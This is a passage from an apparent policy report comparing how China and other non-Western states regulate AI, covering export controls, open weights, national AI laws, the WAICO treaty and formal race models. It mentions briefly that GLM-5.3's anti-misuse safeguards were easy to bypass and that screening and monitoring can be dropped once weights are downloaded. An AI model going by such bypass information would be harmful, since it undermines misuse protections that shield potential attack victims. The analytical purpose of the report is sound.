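Officials had also discussed a limit that would have hurt the industry more. In July, the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about restricting foreign users' downloads of model weights, according to people cited in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the discussions also covered unreleased models. Industry participants reportedly warned regulators against tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI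 Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Three months later, the ministries proposed automatic licences for open releases.

Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the October text reflected many of the companies' concerns. So the ministries considered a real limit on open models and chose a much less burdensome one. They may have kept some power to restrict open models, because a company can't get any licence for a technology that China bans from export. If officials decided that a general model with strong hacking capabilities counted as malware-writing technology, they could stop its open release. A narrower reading would cover only tools built to write malware.

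### The case for open weights

China's support for open-weight models costs it control over who uses them. Beijing accepts this because it expects several benefits.

Some of these decisions come from China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). A company that can't serve millions of foreign users from its own data centres can publish its model for them to run on their own hardware, and outside developers then improve it for free. Chinese chipmakers can adjust their hardware and software to a published model without waiting for its developer.

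Open weights also serve security as China defines it. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open models "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

China also benefits diplomatically when other countries adopt its models. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects those countries to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with the models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) disputes the common reading of Xi's July call for openness as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risk. Webster points out that Xi's phrase about open source goes back to the 2017 AI plan and that Xi also called for security and control in the speech.

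Chinese companies have their own reasons for releasing models openly or keeping them closed. Li Zixuan of Z.ai says the company learned from DeepSeek that an open model brings fame, and that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's closed service. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba closed the best model in one Qwen series before returning to open release. Webster attributes Alibaba's closed release to its cloud business. Chinese companies often keep models closed to protect revenue, so closure alone is weak evidence of restraint.

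### The case against, and proposals for tiers

At the court's roundtable, Gu Lingyun also raised the main objection to publishing weights, which is that nobody can recall or trace them afterward. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that this matters little, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States already has stronger ones. That argument applies better to mass attacks than to a small group that needs one good exploit and can rent enough chips to find it.

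Webster thinks dissidents' use of open models is unlikely to change Beijing's mind, since the state already monitors the platforms they would use to reach people. Cyberattacks on Chinese systems are a more plausible trigger, as is proof that a model can help make a new pathogen. A disaster that people traced to a Chinese model would also hurt the country's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did.

Some Chinese experts told Webster that American companies, being ahead, would probably run into extraordinary dangers first, giving Beijing time to block a similar Chinese release. This is a reasonable defence of waiting, but it depends on the American companies reporting what they find and on their lead being long enough for Beijing to act. Beijing will have less warning as Chinese developers catch up.

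Several scholars want stricter treatment for more capable models. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

| Technology | Treatment under Chen's proposal |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Open release after filing with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core technology bearing on national security | No open release in principle, or only within a strictly controlled group |

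Huang Li proposes a list of forbidden releases: weights that would help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, and parameters that people could use to find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's proposal directly targets frontier risk, while Chen's tiers could also protect valuable technology. Read literally, Huang's rule on computer weaknesses would stop developers from publishing the weights of almost every strong coding model, so it would hurt the industry far more than the October draft.

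Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing was converging on a tiered system with a security review for frontier models. The October draft only partly supports this. The ministries separated banned, restricted and free technologies, but an automatic licence is much weaker than the assessment Chen wanted. Yuyuan Tantian defends openness as a safety measure, arguing that far more organizations can afford to test a large model than to train one. Outside testers can find faults in an open model, but finding them does not fix the copies people have already downloaded.

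### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and Z.ai wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. The company missed its announced release date and published the weights on 28 August.

The company's own tests explain the concern:

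| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, with two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, with six hours | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than two leading American models at finding flaws but still scored lower at exploiting them. The largest gains were in the steps closest to a real attack.

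A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) also reports that Z.ai said it had added protections that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training becomes part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring. This may be one reason Fasano and colleagues found the safeguards so easy to get past.

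Z.ai published the full weights of GLM-5.3, and anyone may run, modify and sell services based on them under the company's own licence. IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports one security condition, which requires an organization with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to undergo a security review before it offers the model to outsiders as a service. The condition covers the largest cloud companies, which usually have security teams, and leaves out small hosts that may have none. That would be an odd choice if misuse were the only concern, so Z.ai may also want some influence over big companies that profit from its model.

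The delay is still evidence that frontier risk can affect a Chinese developer's decisions. Z.ai missed its own deadline while competing with other open models, and it gave safety as the reason. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, so a voluntary delay stands out.

But the delay slowed only the spread of a finished model. Z.ai's engineers could go on training a successor during those two weeks. The company also kept to open release after seeing the test results, when it could have offered the model only through its own service. And because the company made the decision, it does not show that the state would have ordered a delay if Z.ai had wanted to publish at once.

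### Doing without Nvidia chips

The best example of China accepting slower progress is Beijing's resistance to buying chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market. Jordamøn (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in May that Beijing was blocking chips that Washington had spent years deciding whether to sell. By then Huawei was mass-producing alternatives, and one leading Chinese laboratory had launched models on Chinese chips.

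The sacrifice is large if companies follow the policy. Liang estimates that four Huawei chips match one from Nvidia, and that production remains a constraint. A laboratory that gave up 10,000 Nvidia chips would need 40,000 from Huawei. If it could get only 20,000, a three-month training run would take six months, even if the software worked equally well.

The Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips and spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that limited computing power held back Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. American export controls cause much of this shortage, and Beijing's own limits add to it when Washington is willing to sell chips.

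It is uncertain how much Beijing's block on chip purchases reduces Chinese companies' computing power. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China still lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips, and that Chinese companies also rent computing power through the cloud and smuggle chips. The block may therefore cover only some chips or buyers, and companies can make up part of the loss in these other ways.

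Self-reliance is the most convincing motive. If Chinese companies keep buying Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses customers and Washington keeps the power to cut off supplies in a crisis. Beijing is steering companies towards domestic chips, accepting less computing power now in the hope of controlling its supply later. The preference for domestic chips in public purchasing and new data centres fits this explanation. Officials may also be bargaining for better chips or fewer American restrictions.

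The policy shows that Chinese leaders will tolerate slower AI progress when they expect to be stronger afterwards, so Beijing does not always put speed first. It is weak evidence of whether they would also slow down for safety, because a pause for safety would not give them a chip industry in return.

Slower development doesn't necessarily make AI safer. Several people the Asia Society spoke to in China argued that American limits on computing power can undermine safety. If they are right, Beijing's own limits could have the same effect.

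### What each sacrifice was for

The table adds two earlier cases for comparison: the months some companies waited for chatbot approval in 2023, and the controls on DeepSeek's staff and investors.

| Decision | What China or the company gave up | Main motive | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control draft, 2026 | Some overseas deals, once final | National advantage; frontier risk for malware technology | Probably small |
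| Ban on Meta's purchase of Manus, 2026 | A sale worth at least $2 billion | National advantage | Unclear |
| Limits on Nvidia purchases | Computing power | National advantage, through self-reliance | Probably slower for now |
| Support for open weights | Control over later use | National advantage | Faster |
| Chatbot approvals, 2023 | Months of sales | Political control | Slower launches |
| Controls on DeepSeek, 2025 | Easier hiring and fundraising | National advantage | Possibly slower |
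| Delay of GLM-5.3's weights, 2026 | Two weeks of open release | Frontier risk | None visible |

Some of these decisions had more than one motive. Political control also played a part in the Manus case, for example, because Beijing was asserting authority over a company that had left the country. But on any plausible reading of the table, neither the chip policy nor the ban on the Manus deal was a response to concern about weapons or loss of control.

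China's government has not publicly delayed a leading model for safety, though it could have. The invented figures used earlier put the chance of such a delay at 40 per cent if the state puts restraint first and 5 per cent if it puts speed first. On those figures, an observer who began by thinking the two priorities equally likely, and who sees no delay, should lower the probability that the state puts restraint first from 50 to about 39 per cent.

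The lack of a delay is therefore only moderate evidence against restraint, and even weaker evidence about the years when no Chinese model was dangerous enough to hold back. That explanation has been harder to defend since August 2026, when GLM-5.3's developer thought the model needed extra checks and the state let the developer publish the weights two weeks later.

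## What other non-Western states have chosen

China has developers close to the frontier, so limiting them could slow its progress while the United States kept building. Most other non-Western governments deal with models that foreign companies have already built. If one of these governments adopts a strict rule, its people may get a product late or never, but American and Chinese developers continue as before.

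South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have binding general AI laws, which took effect within six weeks of each other in early 2026. Japan has an AI law without penalties. India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have relied mostly on guidance and on other laws about data and online content.

### What a country without frontier models can control

Such a country can still set conditions for selling AI to its people. How much this achieves depends on the size of the market. A developer that expects $3 million in profit from a country won't spend $5 million to meet its rules, but it probably will if it expects $50 million.

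A government whose country hosts data centres could also ask tenants what they are training, and cut off any that refuse to answer. But host countries compete for tenants, and the best chips come from American companies under export licences whose terms the US government sets.

Governments also buy AI for their hospitals, schools and ministries. They can require safety tests for the products they buy without banning anything, though private customers may still buy untested ones.

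A country that has no frontier models gives up little by adopting a strict rule on them, so the rule is weaker evidence of restraint than it would be in China. The lack of a rule is also hard to interpret, because the government may be relying on foreign tests. If British testers find a flaw before release and the developer fixes it, users in Hanoi benefit without any effort by their own government. That is a reasonable choice for a poor country, although British testers may never check how the model behaves in Vietnamese.

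### South Korea

South Korea's companies train large models, but not the world's most capable ones. The government wants to change that, and under its AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 it aims to make the country one of the top three AI powers. To reduce dependence on foreign models, it is supporting teams that build national foundation models, the large models on which other products run. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the support as graphics processors, data and the right to use the name "K-AI company". Four teams were competing in August 2026, and the government plans to narrow the field through assessments every six months until 2027.

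The same government enforces the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT's outline (2026) lists 17 articles in the chapter on developing the technology and the industry. Six other articles, 31 to 36, contain the main duties for companies and the related procedures.

Most of those duties are forms of social protection. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI and label realistic synthetic images, video and audio. "High-impact" systems, such as those used in health care, energy, transport and education, need risk management, human oversight and records.

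Article 32 covers the most advanced models. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists three criteria: more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The three American state laws use the same compute threshold. The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can also fall under the high-impact rules.

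When the law took effect, the safety duty applied to no one because the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Yet the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Either officials did not accept such outside estimates or the other two criteria excluded the model. Developers have released much stronger models since January, so that assessment is a poor guide to which models the article should cover now.

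#### Fines and tests

The ministry has put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, so ordinary fines can't begin before 2027. It makes exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The law's duties have applied since January. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend them.

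Critics think the difference is small. According to ministry documents quoted in an opinion article published by IAPP, the delay should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". In *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, Lee (2025) describes campaigners calling the regulation "virtually non-existent" while industry representatives said it would make Korean AI less competitive. Both complaints can be partly right, because a small company may spend months working out whether its product counts as high-impact even if nobody ever fines it. In July, six months after the law took effect, companies were still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI, according to the business newspaper Edaily.

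The fines will remain low even after the delay ends. Article 43 of the Act caps them at 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the thresholds for having to appoint a representative in South Korea, the maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of revenue. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models is at least a thousand times higher as a share of revenue. The ministry also can't fine a company directly for breaching the safety duty in Article 32. It must first order the company to correct or stop the violation, and can then fine it for ignoring the order. For a large developer, losing access to Korean customers would be a far greater threat than the fine.

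South Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, all after release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found no legal or institutional channel through which the government could receive models for testing before release. When the newspaper asked whether it would introduce one, the ministry did not answer. It pointed out that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models, whereas the Korean institute had published results for Kanana, a model by the internet company Kakao. Publishing results can embarrass a developer into fixing a fault, but a test after release comes too late to stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

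#### Changes since January

Parliament first amended the law in December 2025, before it took effect, and the amendment's section on public purchasing came into force on 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a new system for confirming which AI products public bodies should consider first. The government is using procurement to create customers for AI companies. It can also use procurement to promote safety, because under Article 35, state bodies are to favour high-impact products that have undergone an impact assessment.

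Members of parliament then proposed nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August, which 안 (2026) summarizes in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One bill, from members of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. Others would loosen the law, for example by removing the label requirement when AI only corrects colours or fills in a background. All nine were still pending in August. They show that some lawmakers want stronger control of frontier risk, but not that parliament will accept the drawbacks.

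### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its first standalone AI law on 10 December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced AI provisions in a statute on the digital technology industry that the Assembly had passed only in the summer of 2025. The law covers Vietnamese and foreign organizations operating in the country, but Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including authority governance measures enters into force* notes an exemption for AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography.

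Vietnam's law requires providers to classify each system as high, medium or low risk before they deploy it, according to the state news agency VietnamPlus. Self-classification lets a company launch without waiting for an official, but it also gives the company a reason to choose a low tier, so the law's effect depends on whether officials check. The tiers sort applications by risk, whereas South Korea's compute threshold covers only a few very large models.

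The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives systems already in operation extra time to comply and lets them keep running unless they cause serious risks. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), systems in health care, education and finance have 18 months from the law's start, until September 2027, and others have 12 months, until March 2027. Hospitals and banks get the longer delay even though mistakes there can do great harm, perhaps because replacing a system that doctors or lenders depend on is slow and has its own risks.

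Vietnam is a one-party Communist state next to China, but its AI law draws heavily on the EU's AI Act. Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of the law's concepts as taken from the EU act and notes that many provisions still needed detailed government rules. Vietnam controls political content mainly through its cybersecurity and internet laws, so it did not need to copy China's filing tests to keep chatbots under political control.

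The government presents the law as a way to attract business. Vietnam Briefing, a publication for investors, says it reflects a wish to assert digital sovereignty, become more competitive and draw high-quality investment. Vietnam is also investing in AI and semiconductors. Clear rules can help if they reassure foreign companies that officials won't impose new requirements after they build a factory or data centre. This law offers only part of that assurance because it leaves so much to later decrees.

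Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the country's Law on Artificial Intelligence on 17 November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law sorts systems by risk, bans some uses, including covert manipulation and scoring people by their social behaviour, and requires labels on synthetic content. These are social protections, and several resemble prohibitions in the EU's AI Act. No Kazakh company was building a frontier model that the law could have delayed.

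Kazakhstan combines these rules with an official push for AI. It opened a national supercomputer with Nvidia chips in July 2025 and created a ministry for artificial intelligence and digital development that September. Local developers can use the state's computing power but must still label their output. The two policies would conflict more directly if a foreign company came to Kazakhstan to train a frontier model.

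### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's 2025 Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies took full effect on 1 September of that year. The Act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national AI plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with public policy. If AI violates people's rights, the government can study the case and give the company guidance or advice, but the Act contains no fines.

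Japan's promotion act doesn't exempt companies from other laws, so a company that leaks personal data or uses AI to commit fraud can still be punished. But Japan has declined to give regulators special powers over AI.

This approach may work better in Japan than elsewhere because large Japanese companies often follow official guidance to protect their reputation and their relations with ministries. It gives the government much less influence over a foreign developer with few staff in the country. South Korea is better equipped for that situation because it requires foreign companies above its thresholds to name a local representative.

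Japan's copyright law also makes development easier, since it has allowed companies from 2019 onward to train AI on copyrighted works without permission in most circumstances. In November 2024 the government announced at least 10 trillion yen (around $65 billion) in public support for AI and chips through fiscal 2030. Much of that is meant for semiconductor production rather than AI models.

### India's "innovation over restraint"

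India comes closest to stating a general preference for speed. Its AI Governance Guidelines, published by the electronics and IT ministry in November 2025, list "innovation over restraint" among seven principles. The guidelines say that, other things being equal, India should put responsible innovation ahead of caution. They also say that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage.

The condition "other things being equal" does not settle the hard cases. A model that could help with a cyberattack is not equal to a harmless one, and another of the seven principles concerns safety. The guidelines would not stop an official from restricting such a model under an existing law, but officials are expected to start by assuming that development should go ahead.

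India had briefly tried the opposite. On 1 March 2024 the ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the permission requirement entirely. Chinese regulators, by contrast, kept a security assessment when they softened their draft rules on generative AI.

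India regulates harmful content and personal data more firmly. Rules in force since 20 February 2026 require labels on realistic synthetic media and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an official or court order. The deadline protects people from deepfakes, but a government could also use it against critics. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act allows penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees (nearly $30 million) for careless handling of personal data, far more than South Korea's AI law permits. Most of the Indian act's duties for companies begin in May 2027.

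India's public support for AI goes mainly to computing power. In March 2024 the cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission, which gives start-ups and researchers subsidized access to chips. To attract data centres, the budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from centres in India. The government did not ask for safety tests of the models run in those centres in return.

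### Chips and data centres in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and land for data centres, but depend on American chips. Neither has a general AI law like South Korea's. The most important limits on their AI industries come from agreements with the United States.

In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it with American partners. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home, and to align its security rules with American ones to keep the technology from reaching others.

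That November, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. With cooling, each chip would need very roughly 2 to 4 kilowatts, so G42's licence covered only 1 to 3 per cent of the capacity planned in Abu Dhabi. Because Washington approves chips in instalments, it can stop if it thinks a buyer has broken the terms. A July 2026 headline published with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* says that the United States has since relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE, after the UAE's support in the Iran conflict.

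The Gulf states have accepted limits on who may use their computers and whose equipment they may buy in order to get more chips, faster. G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The conditions are meant mainly to keep American technology from China and other rivals, so an approved customer could meet them and still train a dangerous model.

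Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up some of its control over data centres. A draft Global AI Hub Law from April 2025 would let certain centres on Saudi soil operate under the laws of a foreign state, much like an embassy. Foreign governments and companies would then worry less about Saudi officials demanding their data. But Saudi Arabia would have little power to inspect what the computers were doing, so any limit on frontier risk would have to come from the foreign state.

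### Singapore, Brazil and Russia

Singapore helps companies test AI but mostly does not require them to. Its AI Verify toolkit, launched in 2022, checks systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. Project Moonshot, added in 2024, tests language models, partly by attacking their safeguards. A January 2026 framework gives advice on AI agents, including limiting their access to tools and requiring a person's approval at certain points.

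A voluntary test can still matter commercially if a bank or hospital refuses to buy a product without one. Singapore's government can encourage such requirements at little cost, and other countries can copy the tools. But a company with a bad result does not have to publish it or delay its launch. Singapore does use binding law for narrower problems, such as its 2024 ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections.

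Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, is much closer to the European model. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but it still needs the approval of the Chamber of Deputies to become law, so companies do not yet have to comply with it. The Senate's text would set duties for high-risk uses and for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk, with fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil. Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 provides for 23 billion reais of investment.

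Russia's national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024, aims for wider use of AI and technological independence by 2030. A 2020 law lets companies test technologies such as driverless vehicles with exemptions from ordinary rules, and major companies have signed a voluntary code of ethics. Russia had not adopted a general AI statute by the end of 2025. It controls political speech through its broader internet laws. Western sanctions limit its access to advanced chips, so slow progress at its laboratories would not be evidence that it chose to hold back.

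### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would be a natural place for non-Western states to write down a shared approach to restraint, if they had one. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi describing it as an answer to the call of the Global South.

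More countries have joined since. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, Xinhua reported.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists the 37 members that had signed by the end of July:

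| Region | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 16 | China, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Serbia, Georgia |

South Korea, Japan, India, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not on that list. Kenya is on it, and was also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024.

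#### What members undertake

The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement aims to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address AI risks together. The organization will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, coordinate technical standards, and encourage open-source development. It deals only with civilian AI.

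None of these purposes or functions requires a member to test a model, delay a release or pass an AI law. The firmest duty Magliveras describes is to pay an annual contribution, on a scale adapted from the UN's Universal Postal Union. A member can leave with a year's notice but still has to pay what it owes.

A council of all members will make decisions by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must be present. With 38 members, that means at least 26. If only 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough even if all of them voted. Fewer than half of the members could therefore carry a decision, which might matter if China wanted support for a technical standard.

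The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first to ratify it, and two more ratifications were still needed in early November. Magliveras warns that starting with so few members could turn a supposedly global organization into a bilateral arrangement.

The members have an interest in adopting AI. According to SESEC, one of the organization's priorities is to advance "AI+" initiatives, a term that is also the name of China's own programme for spreading AI. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* quotes an Asian diplomat who says that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries "left behind in the AI race". For a government in that position, the more urgent danger may be that its doctors and farmers never get useful AI. Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for management and innovation in public services,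 represented the country at the ceremony, according to a photograph caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

The organization could still affect restraint later. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, argues that institutions shape accepted practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. Chinese trainers who teach foreign officials the filing system would spread its methods of content control. They could also spread tests for weapons risks or loss of control, but China would first have to include such tests in its own binding rules. SESEC asks whether members with limited technical capacity will adopt Chinese-led standards by default, since a country that can't evaluate a standard would struggle to object to it.

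### Is there a non-Western approach?

The ten countries have all looked for ways to help their AI industries or attract foreign ones. They differ far more in the limits they have adopted.

| Country | Binding general AI law | Reach over frontier models | When penalties start | What the state spends or offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, if other criteria are met | Ordinary fines in 2027 at the earliest | Chips and data for national models; priority in procurement |
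| Vietnam | Yes, since March 2026 | Sorts applications by risk | Existing systems have until March or September 2027 to comply | Investment in AI and chips |
| Kazakhstan | Yes, since January 2026 | Sorts systems by risk | Duties apply since January 2026 | National supercomputer |
| Japan | Yes, but to promote AI | Guidance only | No penalties in the Act | At least 10 trillion yen for AI and chips |
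| India | No; guidelines | Guidance only | Main data protection duties start in May 2027 | Subsidized chips; tax holiday for cloud companies |
| UAE | No | Conditions on American chips | Set by US licences | Land and energy for a 5-gigawatt campus |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Conditions on American chips | Set by US licences | State-owned AI company; proposed "data embassies" |
| Singapore | No; voluntary tests | Voluntary | None for failing a voluntary test | Free testing tools |
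| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in 2024 | Duties proposed in the bill | Not before the bill becomes law | 23 billion reais planned |
| Russia | None by the end of 2025 | No general duty by then | None under a general AI law by then | Exemptions for testing new technology |

South Korea stands out in this group because it has a binding safety duty specifically for the most advanced models. But the duty covered no model when it took effect, and officials had no channel for testing models before release. There is therefore very little evidence that these countries would give up sales or development to reduce frontier risk. They have been more willing to accept costs for social protection, through duties on labels, personal data and high-risk uses.

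This pattern also appears in the West. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, and New York cut its maximum penalties before its law took effect. Vietnam borrowed much of its law from the EU. Japan chose guidance and South Korea chose binding duties, though both are democracies and American allies. WAICO's members also differ. Vietnam and Kazakhstan adopted binding statutes when Russia had none.

A government's position in the AI industry explains some of the differences better. The Gulf states need chips, so they accept American conditions. South Korea wants its own foundation models, so it set a threshold high enough to exempt its developers for now. But ten countries are too few to establish this explanation, especially since they also differ in wealth, legal tradition and political system. Singapore is rich and capable enough to impose binding tests, but has chosen not to.

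The three binding laws are also too new for their enforcement records to mean much. South Korea could begin fining companies in 2027 and order a dangerous service to stop, or it could extend the delay. Vietnam's officials could check how companies classify their systems or accept whatever they report. The text of these laws reveals little about whether a government plans to enforce them gradually or not at all.

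The most useful evidence bearing on China would come if one of South Korea's subsidized teams trained a model that met the criteria in Article 32. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the competition to build national models, would then have to enforce the safety duty against a model it had helped pay for.

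## What formal models say about races between strict and lenient states

A state that limits its AI developers may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Some American officials and AI companies go further and treat every month gained as worth more to national security than any safety that oversight could provide. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 article, criticizes this view and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" narrative.

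Economists and political scientists have tested such reasoning with formal models. They describe a race in a few equations and work out what self-interested players would do. A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit China or the United States. In this section, restraint means limits on frontier risk, because the models are about disasters, not forbidden content.

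### The 2013 race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on or criticizes. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

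A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, the loss a team feels when a rival wins safely. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing the race. Its limit depends on when the follower would rather cut corners than accept defeat:

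1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of success.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e.
4. The follower therefore cuts corners if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as s being greater than Δ/e.

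The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead and e = 0.4, it chooses 0.5, and the chance falls to 50 per cent. In the second case the follower could still win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it.

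The two cases have the same technology and the same lead, and differ only in the level of rivalry. At e = 0.2, the leader could choose complete safety. A narrower lead reduces safety because it leaves the leader less room for precautions.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to teams with e = 1 and capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

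| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, because each has more rivals to beat. More information can also increase the danger. In this example, teams that know nothing can't tell whether they are close to a rival, and cutting corners on safety improves their chances of winning too little to justify the risk. Once two teams learn that they are nearly level, the leader drops almost all its precautions.

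Both findings have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little.

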